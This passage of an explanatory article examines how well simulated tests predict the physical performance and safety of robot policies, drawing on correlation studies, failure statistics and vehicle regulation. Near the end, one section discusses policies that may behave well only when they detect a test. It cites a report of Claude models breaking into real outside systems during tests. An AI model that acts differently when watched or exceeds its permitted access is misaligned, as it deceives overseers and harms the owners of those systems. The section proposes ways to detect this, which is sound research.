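The correlation is 0.91, but the simulator wrongly ranks B above C. A developer who trusted the simulator would ship B, whose physical success rate is 10 percentage points lower than C's. The MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. If every simulated score were 40 points lower, neither the correlation nor the MMRV would change, even though the simulator would then underestimate all three versions.

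### The robot hand's simulated scores

In an early example, OpenAI's robot hand, simulated scores predicted little about physical performance. Akkaya and colleagues tested seven policies on the block-turning task, each in 500 simulated trials and ten physical ones. Trials stopped at 50 rotations. The first row of the table comes from the original 2018 experiments.

| Policy | Simulated mean | Simulated median | Physical mean | Physical median |
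|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 50 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 50 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 50 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, small | 21.0 | 15 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | 34.4 | 50 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, large | 40.5 | 50 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, XL | 45.0 | 50 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic ranges, XXL | 46.7 | 50 | 32.0 | 42 |

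In 2019, the simulated test was too easy to separate six of the seven policies. All six had a simulated median of 50, the highest possible score, while their physical medians ranged from 1 to 42.

The simulated means separate the policies better but rank two important policies in the wrong order. The policy trained on hand-chosen ranges scored higher than the "large" automatic one in simulation (42.5 vs. 40.5) but lower on the robot (2.7 vs. 13.3). Both had trained for the same time with the same settings. The simulated test drew its worlds from the hand-chosen ranges, so only the first policy was tested in the worlds it had trained on. Testing any policy in its own training worlds gives it the same advantage.

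The correlation between mean simulated and mean physical scores was 0.69 across the seven policies tested in 2019. Part of this correlation is unsurprising because the small, medium and large policies are snapshots from one training run, and longer training improved scores in both settings.

When the researchers reran the 2018 policy a year later with the same network, its physical median fell from 13 to 2, which they attributed to changes in the hand and the simulator. The simulated mean fell by less than a quarter, while the physical mean fell by more than three quarters. Paired trials therefore need repeating after the hardware changes, because the earlier relationship between simulated and physical scores may no longer hold.

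### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how well a simulator predicts physical performance and sought to improve it. They trained nine navigation agents in simulation to reach a given point. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles, built a simulated copy, and ran each agent from the same starting points in both. The 405 physical runs took about 40 hours.

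The first comparison used the settings of a public competition held in 2019. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their physical success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and physical success was only 0.18. One cause was the way the simulator handled collisions. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, while the physical robot stopped on contact, and the agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. The scoring program then measured a straight line between the start and end of each slide, so an agent could get credit for a path that ran through the wall.

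Kadian and colleagues then tested the same agents in modified versions of the simulator, with and without sliding and at 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. With no sliding and no movement error, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

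The researchers used the same physical runs to choose these settings and to measure the improvement, so the new figures probably overstate how well the simulator predicts physical scores. The best setting is also odd, since real robots do not move exactly as commanded. The researchers suspect that their model of the movement errors was wrong.

Simulated scores also predict physical ones better when the simulator matches the robot's own tasks. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) examined policies trained on physical demonstrations. Their physical scores correlated at −0.475 with scores on a general-purpose simulated benchmark, but at 0.895 with scores in simulations designed to copy the physical tasks.

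*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) includes a much larger study, in which 960 policies trained in simulation were run on a physical robot. Policies that coped well in simulation with object colors absent from their training also tended to do well on the robot. This suggests testing policies under unfamiliar simulated conditions, although color is only one kind of shift. Such tests are more informative than tests in familiar conditions because moving to hardware is itself a shift.

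### Current evidence

Recent work on manipulation builds on SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests from 2024. SIMPLER compared simulated and physical runs of policies trained on real data, and identified differences between simulation and reality in appearance and robot control as the main obstacles to predicting physical scores.

Newer systems copy a particular scene. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated tabletop from a single video. They compared simulated and physical success for three policies on each of three harder tasks and five policies on each of four easier ones. Across the seven tasks, the correlation averaged 0.91 and the MMRV averaged 0.018.

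Ranawaka and colleagues also tested the same policies in PolaRiS, a 2025 system that reconstructs scenes from video scans, and found much weaker agreement. Every policy scored zero in PolaRiS on the trash-disposal task, so the correlation for that task is undefined. PolaRiS's developers recommend briefly fine-tuning policies on its simulated data first, but the researchers skipped this step to test existing policies unchanged. Their results therefore don't show how well PolaRiS predicts physical scores when used as recommended.

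*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian splatting to render the scene and a separate physics model to move the objects. On two tasks, three policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the physical robot.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators, including SIMPLER, under deliberate changes to the scene, the objects or the instructions. It covers five VLAs, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones.

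| Simulator | Policies compared | Physical trials for each policy | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimFoundry | 3 or 5 | 25 per task | 0.81 to 0.995 | 0.91 |
| PolaRiS, without fine-tuning | 3 or 5 | 25 per task | −0.40 to 0.82 | 0.31 |
| DREAM | 3 | 15 per task | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.99 |
| REALM | 5 | 5 per task and kind of change | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.79 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | 5 per task and kind of change | 0.24 to 0.99 | 0.73 |
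| SIMPLER | 5 | 5 per task and kind of change | 0.09 to 0.70 | 0.40 |

The rows can't be used to rank the simulators, because the tasks and policies differ and the last three simulators were tested under harder conditions. Policies tested in RoboWorld, a learned video simulator, also ranked in largely the same order as they did in physical tests.

These studies make it reasonable to use a well-matched simulator to discard clearly weaker policies, but they give much less reason to expect its success rates to match those on physical robots.

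### The right order with the wrong success rate

In one SimFoundry task, a robot had to put a bowl on a plate and then a cup in the bowl. Ranawaka and colleagues ran three VLAs that they had fine-tuned on 50 physical demonstrations:

| Policy | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 64% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 40% |

The correlation between simulated and physical scores is 0.88, and the MMRV is zero. Yet π0, which failed about two thirds of the time in simulation, never failed in 25 physical trials. The best linear fit does not correct this, because it predicts a 110% success rate for π0.5.

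The trash-disposal task is similar. The best policy succeeded in 4% of simulated trials and 48% of physical ones, and the correlation was 0.91.

Simulated scores can also be too high or too low. On a table-clearing task, one policy succeeded in 28% of simulated trials but 8% of physical ones. SO-101 Bench's simulated scores were also too high, while simulated success rates in Sato and colleagues' tests were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, or one or two trials in 15. Correcting such errors requires physical trials of each policy, as in SureSim.

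Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average correlation between simulated and physical success on their three harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated robot partway through, for example with the drawer already open. They still compared the simulated scores with physical success on the whole task, so the two scores no longer measure the same thing. Starting partway through may still help to rank policies and locate their weak steps.

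### How a high correlation can mislead

Many of these correlations rest on very few policies. If simulated and physical scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still produce a correlation of 0.88 or higher about one time in six. With five policies, a measured correlation of 0.9 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. With 20 policies, the interval would run from 0.76 to 0.96. (Short physical tests have the opposite effect, since random error in the scores usually lowers the correlation, so some simulators may be better than their figures suggest.)

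A wide spread of skill among the policies can also raise the correlation. SimFoundry's highest correlation, 0.995, is for a task where the robot put a marker in a cup. Two policies succeeded in 28% and 40% of physical trials, and the other three in 88% to 92%. Almost any working simulator would separate those two groups. Among the best three policies, the correlation is 0.5, but their physical scores differ by only one trial in 25, which is too little to tell whether the simulator ranks them correctly. A developer choosing between two recent versions of the same policy usually faces this harder comparison.

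Pooling results can have the same effect. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, combining results from several difficulty levels. If some conditions are hard for every policy in both simulation and the physical world, they raise the correlation even if simulated scores don't distinguish between the policies. *X2Real* tests one policy on many tasks and finds a correlation of 0.74 for success and 0.84 for partial progress. These correlations indicate how well its simulator identifies difficult tasks, but they can't show which of two policies is better.

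The biggest problem for sim-to-real transfer is that most of these studies test policies trained on physical data. A policy trained in the simulator may depend on its errors, as the sliding agents did. Ranawaka and colleagues' results on storing a marker in a drawer include both kinds of policy:

| Policy | Training demonstrations | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Simulated | 16% | 4% |
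| π0 | Physical | 4% | 48% |
| π0 | Both | 40% | 80% |
| π0.5 | Simulated | 60% | 20% |
| π0.5 | Physical | 20% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Both | 60% | 92% |

For π0.5, the simulator and the physical robot rank the policies trained on simulated and on physical demonstrations in opposite orders. The correlation between simulated and physical scores across all six rows is 0.31. The researchers calculated a correlation of 0.915 for three policies trained only on physical demonstrations of this task. They also used simulated scores to choose which saved version of each policy to run on the robot, which tends to inflate the simulated scores.

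Policies with nearly identical simulated scores can perform very differently on a physical robot. In one study of trash disposal with a two-armed robot, researchers trained four policies on simulated demonstrations that contained different numbers of object variants. The policies scored 97% or 98% in simulation with the original objects, but 0%, 9%, 45% and 28% on the robot. Judging by the simulated scores alone, the extra variants made no difference.

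Finally, most of the comparisons use conditions close to those in training. The SimFoundry researchers drew starting positions from the same ranges in simulation and on the robot, and they tested with the objects they had scanned. Such a test would not reveal that a policy had learned a proxy goal, even if the simulated and physical scores agreed closely.

### Do policies fail for the same reasons?

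A simulator could predict the right success rate but the wrong reasons for failure. For example, the kitchen arm might fail in 30% of simulated kitchens because it drops mugs, and in 30% of physical kitchens because it carries them to the wrong end. A developer relying on the simulator would then try to stop the arm dropping mugs instead of correcting where it takes them.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tests a weaker version of this idea, by asking whether the same kinds of change do the most damage in both settings. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, moved objects, reworded instructions, or substituted objects the policies had not handled before. For a policy with success rate $S_d$ under change $d$, they calculated

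$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are its success rates under the least and most damaging kinds of change. A value of 0 marks the mildest change for that policy and 1 the most damaging. The table gives averages over the five policies.

| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
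| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |

In REALM, the four kinds of change had the same order of severity as on the real robot. In VLA-Arena, moving objects hurt performance most and new objects hurt it relatively little, so a developer relying on that simulator might have collected the wrong training data. The simulators that better reproduced the robot's pattern also ranked the policies more accurately, although three simulators are too few to establish a rule.

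The researchers improved REALM's predictions by fine-tuning each policy on a few simulated demonstrations before the test. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with physical results. With 20, the ranking of policies was still reasonable, but the pattern of performance drops matched the physical robot's less closely than with no fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks and so reacted less to changes such as new wording. They found the best number of demonstrations by comparing simulated results with physical results they already had, which a developer would not have before testing a new robot.

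Agreement about kinds of change doesn't show whether simulation predicts which individual trials fail. Paired trials like SureSim's can test this, but SimFoundry's can't, because the researchers deliberately matched only the range of starting positions, not each position. A policy can also behave differently in trials with the same outcome. In one *X2Real* task, the policy succeeded both in simulation and on the robot, but in different ways.

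None of these success measures records what the robot did when it failed, so the existing correlations provide almost no evidence about whether a simulator can predict that a physical robot will pursue a proxy goal.

### Predictions made before the physical trials

Kadian and colleagues adjusted their simulator after seeing the physical results, and most other studies calculate agreement once both sets of scores are available. Researchers could instead publish their predictions before the physical trials. Such a test would work as follows:

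1. One team fixes the simulator and at least 20 policies, including several of similar skill and some trained entirely in simulation.
2. A second team chooses changes that the policies did not meet in training, such as a tray at the right end of the counter, and specifies the physical kitchens.
3. The first team simulates those kitchens and publishes a forecast for each one, giving the probability that the mug ends up on the tray, at the left end, or anywhere else.
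4. The second team runs the physical trials and records which of these happened, without seeing the forecasts.
5. Both teams compare the forecasts with a simple alternative that uses only the policy's physical results in ordinary kitchens.

A suitable score for a forecast is the *Brier score*,

$$B = \sum_{k}(p_k - o_k)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the forecast probability of outcome $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Suppose the simulator gives a probability of 0.10 to the tray, 0.85 to the left end and 0.05 to anywhere else, and the arm goes left. The score is about 0.04. A forecast of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, based on how well the arm did when trays were on the left, would score about 1.78. If the simulator did no better than this alternative over many moved trays, it would have added nothing to what the ordinary physical trials already revealed.

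With 20 policies and 50 kitchens, the test would take 1,000 physical trials, fewer than a quarter of the runs that Atreya and colleagues organized for RoboArena. The teams should score each kind of change separately, because a simulator may predict the effects of one kind well and another badly.

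## Can passing in simulation show that a physical deployment is safe?

Suppose the kitchen arm succeeds in 99% of attempts, both in simulation and in a real kitchen. A customer still doesn't know what happens in the other 1%. If the arm stops and holds on to the mug, someone has to take the mug out of the gripper. If it sets a plastic cup on a lit burner, the kitchen may catch fire. An arm that fails in 5% of attempts by stopping is safer than one that fails in 1% by starting fires, but a test that counts only successes would rank the second arm higher.

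Success rates also don't reflect harm that happens during a successful attempt. If an arm hits a child's hand on its way to the tray but still delivers the mug, the attempt counts as a success. A safety test therefore has to count harmful events separately, whether or not the robot completes its task.

Self-driving taxis can have a good average safety record and still have a dangerous fault. According to Waymo's figures, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, over 170 million miles. Yet in April 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 taxis because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). One had entered a flooded, impassable road in San Antonio. Whatever tests Waymo had run, in simulation or on roads, did not prevent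 this. Because few trips encounter flooded roads, such a fault barely changes the average.

### What a clean test record proves

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the probability that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

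Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests don't show that. One failure in $n$ runs raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two failures raise it to about $6.3/n$.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on the harm and on how often the robot acts. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so a dangerous event on 1 trip in 1,000 would happen about 500 times a week. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million trips without such an event, or six weeks of driving at that scale. Simulation is attractive because it can supply the runs without putting three million passengers at risk.

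The rule applies only if the tests are independent and resemble the situations the robot will meet. If 3,000 runs take place in ten simulated kitchens, and the arm's failures depend mainly on the kitchen, the company learns little more than it would from ten tests. If the company retrains the arm after every failure and reruns the same kitchens until the arm passes in all of them, it also needs to test in new kitchens before it can use the rule.

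Someone or something also has to notice the failures. Li and colleagues, in their survey of tests for physical programs, cite a benchmark on which the best of 13 automatic failure detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it recognizes. If a detector got 77% of each right, it would raise about 690 false alarms in 3,000 flawless runs, and people would have to review them. If they cleared every alarm, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 770, because the detector would have missed 23% of any real failures.

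### From the simulated rate to the physical rate

The rule of three limits the failure rate in the simulator. To say anything about the robot, the developer must also limit how often the robot fails where the simulator predicts success:

$$p_{\text{robot}} \;\le\; p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

Here $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the probability that the policy fails in a simulated situation, and $d$ is the probability that the policy passes the simulated copy of a situation but the robot fails in the physical one. The inequality holds for any simulator, because whenever the robot fails, the policy either fails or passes the simulated copy of that situation.

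Suppose the kitchen arm completes 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, so $p_{\text{sim}}$ is at most 0.001. The company also runs 60 paired trials, and the arm passes both halves of every pair. By the rule of three, $d$ is at most 3/60, or 0.05, so the physical failure rate is at most 0.051. But the 60 physical runs alone give a bound of 0.05, so the simulated runs add nothing. To lower the bound on $d$ to 0.001, the company would need 3,000 clean paired trials, and the physical runs in those trials would be enough to bound the failure rate at 0.001 without the simulator.

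SureSim had the same difficulty and did not reduce the number of physical trials needed for the policy that almost always succeeded. Statistics on passes and failures cannot certify a very low physical failure rate when there are only a few physical trials. A developer who wants to rely on the simulator needs a different kind of evidence, such as measurements showing that its friction, cameras and motor delays match the robot's in the situations that matter.

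### Clean tests and wrong goals

Suppose a share $q$ of the test situations are distinguishing, meaning that they would reveal a proxy goal. The probability that $n$ random tests include none of them is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. An arm that always carries mugs to the left end of the counter would therefore get a perfect score in more than a third of such test programs.

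| Share of distinguishing situations | None in 100 tests | None in 1,000 tests | None in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row describes a simulator in which the tray cannot move. A million runs there without a failure would put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the arm's failure rate in kitchens with the tray on the left. This bound would be correct but would not cover kitchens with the tray on the right.

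Failures caused by a proxy goal are also distributed differently from failures caused by clumsiness. Suppose two models of robot arm are each sold to 10,000 homes, and each has an average success rate of 99%. The first has a weak grip and drops one mug in a hundred in every home. The second always goes left, so it misplaces every mug in the 1% of homes where the tray is on the right. The average success rate is the same for both arms, so it doesn't show that all of the second arm's failures occur in the same 100 homes.

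This regularity makes a proxy goal easy to expose with the right test. A tester who moves the tray to the right on purpose needs only one test, while random testing needs 299 to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one kitchen from the 1% with the tray on the right.

### What a failed test shows

Passing a simulated test shows only that one policy avoided one kind of harm in one simulated scene. A failed test can be enough by itself to justify delaying a launch. If the simulated arm puts a plastic cup on a lit burner, the company has a recording of a specific scene to try on the robot, with a cold burner, before launching. The failure may come from a fault in the simulator, but checking takes only a few physical trials.

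An invented example shows how much each test result should change a developer's estimate of the danger. Suppose the physical arm would do something dangerous in 5% of a set of hazardous scenes. The simulator shows the danger in 70% of those scenes and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. A failed test then raises the probability that the physical arm is dangerous in that scene from 5% to 27%, and a pass lowers it to 1.7%. A physical trial is worth running after a failed test, even though the alarm is probably false. A pass is also useful evidence, but only about that scene, and a home contains many others.

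### Searching for failures

Simulation contributes most to safety when testers use it to look for failures. They can fill a scene with hazards, run the policy, and keep adjusting the scene to bring the policy closer to an accident.

A search of this kind deliberately over-represents dangerous scenes, so its raw failure rate is too high. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

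$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\xi_i)}{q(\xi_i)}\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the policy fails in test $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p(\xi_i)$ is the probability of meeting that situation in use, and $q(\xi_i)$ is the probability with which the tester chose it. Suppose that 1% of homes have the tray on the right, but the tester puts it there in half of 200 simulated kitchens. The arm fails in all 100 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02/200, which is the correct 1%.

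Badithela and colleagues note that developers have used this method to estimate the safety of self-driving software, but warn that the real distribution of environments is hard to model and that errors in modeling it can bias the result. If 30% of homes actually had the tray on the right, the estimate of 1% would be thirty times too low, though the search would still have found the fault.

The most detailed example of a failure search for manipulation comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the video-generating model Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the arms move. A test works as follows:

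1. The simulator starts from one image from each camera, along with a written instruction.
2. The policy, a VLA, uses these to choose its next movements.
3. Veo generates the images that the cameras would record during those movements.
4. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the cycle continues for 8 seconds.
5. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

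To create a new scene, the researchers use an image-editing model to change the overhead picture, for instance by adding a brush. A second version of Veo then generates the other three views. They don't have to model the brush's shape, weight or friction, which is much of the work in an ordinary physics simulator.

The researchers compared the results with over 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of the policy on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers then tested the best version in scenes edited with four kinds of change, which they also recreated physically: a colored cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Across the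 kinds of change, simulated and physical success rates had a correlation of 0.86, with a rank violation of 0.06, but the simulated rates were again too low.

A correlation based on four kinds of change is weak evidence, since unrelated scores would correlate at 0.86 or higher about one time in 14. The low simulated success rates could also lead testers to miss a hazard. If the simulated gripper drops a cup too easily, the cup may never reach the burner where the physical arm would have put it.

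The videos also showed how the policy failed. When the instruction named an unfamiliar object, the policy often went to a familiar one. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it approached a banana. A tester exposed this behavior by editing a picture. It resembles the task substitution that other researchers found by swapping camera angles. Choromanski and colleagues do not report whether the physical robot also went for the banana.

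For the safety tests, the researchers generated pairs of pictures and requests, and used a language model to select suitable ones. Each scene had to contain a hazard that a person could recognize only from the picture and the request together. It also had to leave a choice open, such as which of two bottles to pick up, where to put an object down, or how to move near a person. The researchers left out requests that a filter could reject without running the policy, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device.

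In one simulated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so while a pair of scissors lay on it, which could break the screen. When the researchers staged both scenes physically with props, the robot did the same things. A test that scored only whether the robot completed its task might have passed it in the laptop scene.

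These cases show that a simulator can reveal physical dangers before anyone is at risk, but not how many dangers it misses. Choromanski and colleagues don't say how many scenes they searched, what share of the simulated dangers the physical robot reproduced, or how often the robot did something dangerous that the simulator had not predicted. They also acknowledge that Veo sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, simulates contact between small objects poorly, and covers only 8 seconds, which may be too short for a cup on a burner to catch fire.

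*WorldEval* (2025) also proposes using a learned video simulator as a safety detector, and gives the example of a robot that unexpectedly raised both arms. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that learned simulators can be inaccurate for policies unlike those used to tune them. A search for failures puts policies in new situations, so some of the failures it finds will be false alarms, and it will miss some real dangers.

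Testers could plant faults to measure how many a search misses. One team would train 20 robot arms, each with a different proxy goal, and a second team would search for the faults without being told what they were. If the search found all 20, the exact version of the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 14% for proxies like those. Finding nothing in a new arm would then be some evidence that it has no such fault. Without this check, a developer can't tell whether a search found nothing because the arm is safe or because the search is poor.

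### How regulators treat simulation

Regulators of automated vehicles have already had to decide what a simulated pass is worth. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case, especially for situations that are difficult to create on a track or a road. But simulation cannot replace the required physical tests, and approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must run or witness at least the tests that apply to the places where the vehicle will operate. They include these:

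| Test | Place | What the vehicle must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Track | At least 5 minutes, including a swerving vehicle ahead and another close alongside |
| Collision avoidance | Track | A pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, a fallen bicycle |
| Harmless objects | Track | A manhole lid or small branch, without hard braking |
| Following | Track | A vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or more |
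| Cutting in | Track | Vehicles that enter the lane at different speeds and distances |
| Junctions | Road | Crossroads, T-junctions and roundabouts |
| Traffic rules | Road | Speed limits, roadworks, and a stop signal from an officer |

These minimum tests don't include standing water, but the authority can add any situation the vehicle might meet in its approved area of use. For untested conditions, the manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control.

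The regulation also sets out how a manufacturer must show that a simulator is credible. The manufacturer has to:

- state what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable;
- check the code for errors and estimate the numerical error in its calculations;
- find out which parameters affect the results most, and calibrate those carefully;
- compare simulated and physical measurements, such as speeds, positions, detection rates and the time left before a collision;
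- estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins to allow for it.

The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests. The outcome defines the situations in which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence. This assessment examines why the simulator's predictions should hold, which counts of passes and failures can't show. However, the regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulation and reality. The manufacturer chooses the threshold and has to justify it.

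The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, leaves these rules on simulation unchanged. It adds tests for self-parking cars, in which testers take the smallest road user that the car can detect and place it behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space.

A UN forum approved global regulations for automated driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must show that their virtual testing tools meet credibility criteria. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. However, in a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) still describes one of the two texts, a UN Regulation, as a draft. It will count as adopted six months after the notice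 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect in a country only through that country's own rules, as the US road-safety agency NHTSA explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The version of the Global Technical Regulation put to the vote required documentation of each simulator's scope and limitations, according to *ADS* (2026) by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The UN approach may leave assessors more freedom than the EU's list of physical tests does. In a proposal summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission interprets the draft UN Regulation as allowing some of the assessor's confirmatory tests to be virtual, provided the simulator can handle them.

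None of these rules covers a robot arm in a kitchen, and kitchens would be harder to regulate this way. Roads have standard signs, lanes and rights of way, so an authority can write a minimum list of situations, but nobody has a comparable list for homes.

### Could a robot act differently in a simulator?

Simulated tests rely on the assumption that a policy would act the same way in a matching physical scene. That assumption would be false if the policy responded to signs that its surroundings are simulated, such as unnaturally clean edges or perfectly rigid objects.

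This could happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a company trains the kitchen arm on both simulated and physical demonstrations. A program produced the simulated ones and always kept the gripper at least 10 centimeters from any hand. The people who recorded the physical ones often passed closer. Because the look of the images predicts how close the gripper comes to hands, the arm may learn to keep its distance only when the images look computer-generated. It would then pass every simulated safety test but come too close to people's hands at home.

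Robots have shown parts of this pattern. Physical arms have chosen their task based on the camera's position or on a cup and towel, and OpenAI's robot hand inferred properties of its current environment from the first seconds of contact. But these experiments did not test whether a policy had learned to tell simulation from reality and behave differently in each. Training a policy only in simulation, as OpenAI did, does not reward it for learning this, because every environment it trains in is simulated.

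A more worrying possibility is that a policy recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well in order to pass. A small network that turns joint angles into motor commands is unlikely to do this, since it would need some model of its own situation. A VLA built on a large language model could more plausibly do so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but these were software agents, not robots.

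Paired trials alone would not settle the matter. They would show that the arm came closer to hands on the robot than in the simulator, but the cause might be ordinary physics. An experimenter could separate the two by changing the appearance and the physics independently, using a foam hand for safety:

| | Images look photographic | Images look computer-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | Ordinary camera images | Camera images restyled before they reach the policy |
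| Simulator | Scene rebuilt from photographs | Ordinary simulated images |

If the arm kept its distance from the hand in both cells of the right column and came too close in both cells of the left column, the cause would be the appearance of the images. If its behavior differed between the rows instead, the cause would be the physics or some other mismatch between the robot and the simulator. The experimenter should also record whether the arm still completes its task, because restyled images might disrupt its behavior in general.

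### Evidence from outside the simulator

Physical trials can begin with little at stake and become more realistic in stages. The company might start with cold burners, plastic cups and a foam hand, then move to real kitchens with a supervisor who can stop the arm, and then to a few homes at reduced speed. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure, each in a different kitchen, put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, so the next stage should risk only harm that the company could accept at that rate. The kitchens need to differ because 300 mugs in one home would test only one position of the tray. Choromanski and colleagues recommend combining large simulated searches with careful small tests on hardware, but caution that props are never fully realistic and cannot cover every case.

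Monitoring robots in use covers far more trials than any test program. If 1,000 arms each move 20 mugs a day, a failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts will appear about every five days. The company can then correct every arm. EU rules require vehicle manufacturers to report serious accidents without delay and to submit a yearly report on safety in use, including newly identified hazards. After the flooding incident, Waymo further restricted its taxis in bad weather and sent all the affected cars an interim software update while it worked on a full remedy.

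Monitoring detects a failure only after someone has suffered it, which is tolerable for a misplaced mug but not for a house fire. The correction may also fail. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports a November inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 software recall had worked. For the kitchen arm, the company would also have to record where each mug ended up, because a log of only drops and collisions would show nothing wrong if the arm carefully delivered every mug to the wrong end of the counter.

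Developers can also check what a policy responds to before the robot moves anything. They could take photographs from real kitchens, edit them to move the tray from one end of the counter to the other, and compare the actions that the policy chooses for each version. This is a simpler version of the edits that Liu and colleagues use to score whether a policy reacts to the right things. To find cues that nobody suspects, developers could cover each part of the picture in turn and record how much the chosen action changes. If covering the window redirects the arm, the next physical test needs the window in a different place. If covering the tray changes nothing, the policy is probably not using the tray to decide where the arm goes, and the company can learn this without a kitchen that has the tray on the right. However, the method examines only the first movements, and a policy might not respond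 to the tray until the arm has picked up the mug, so developers would need to repeat the check with pictures from later in the task.
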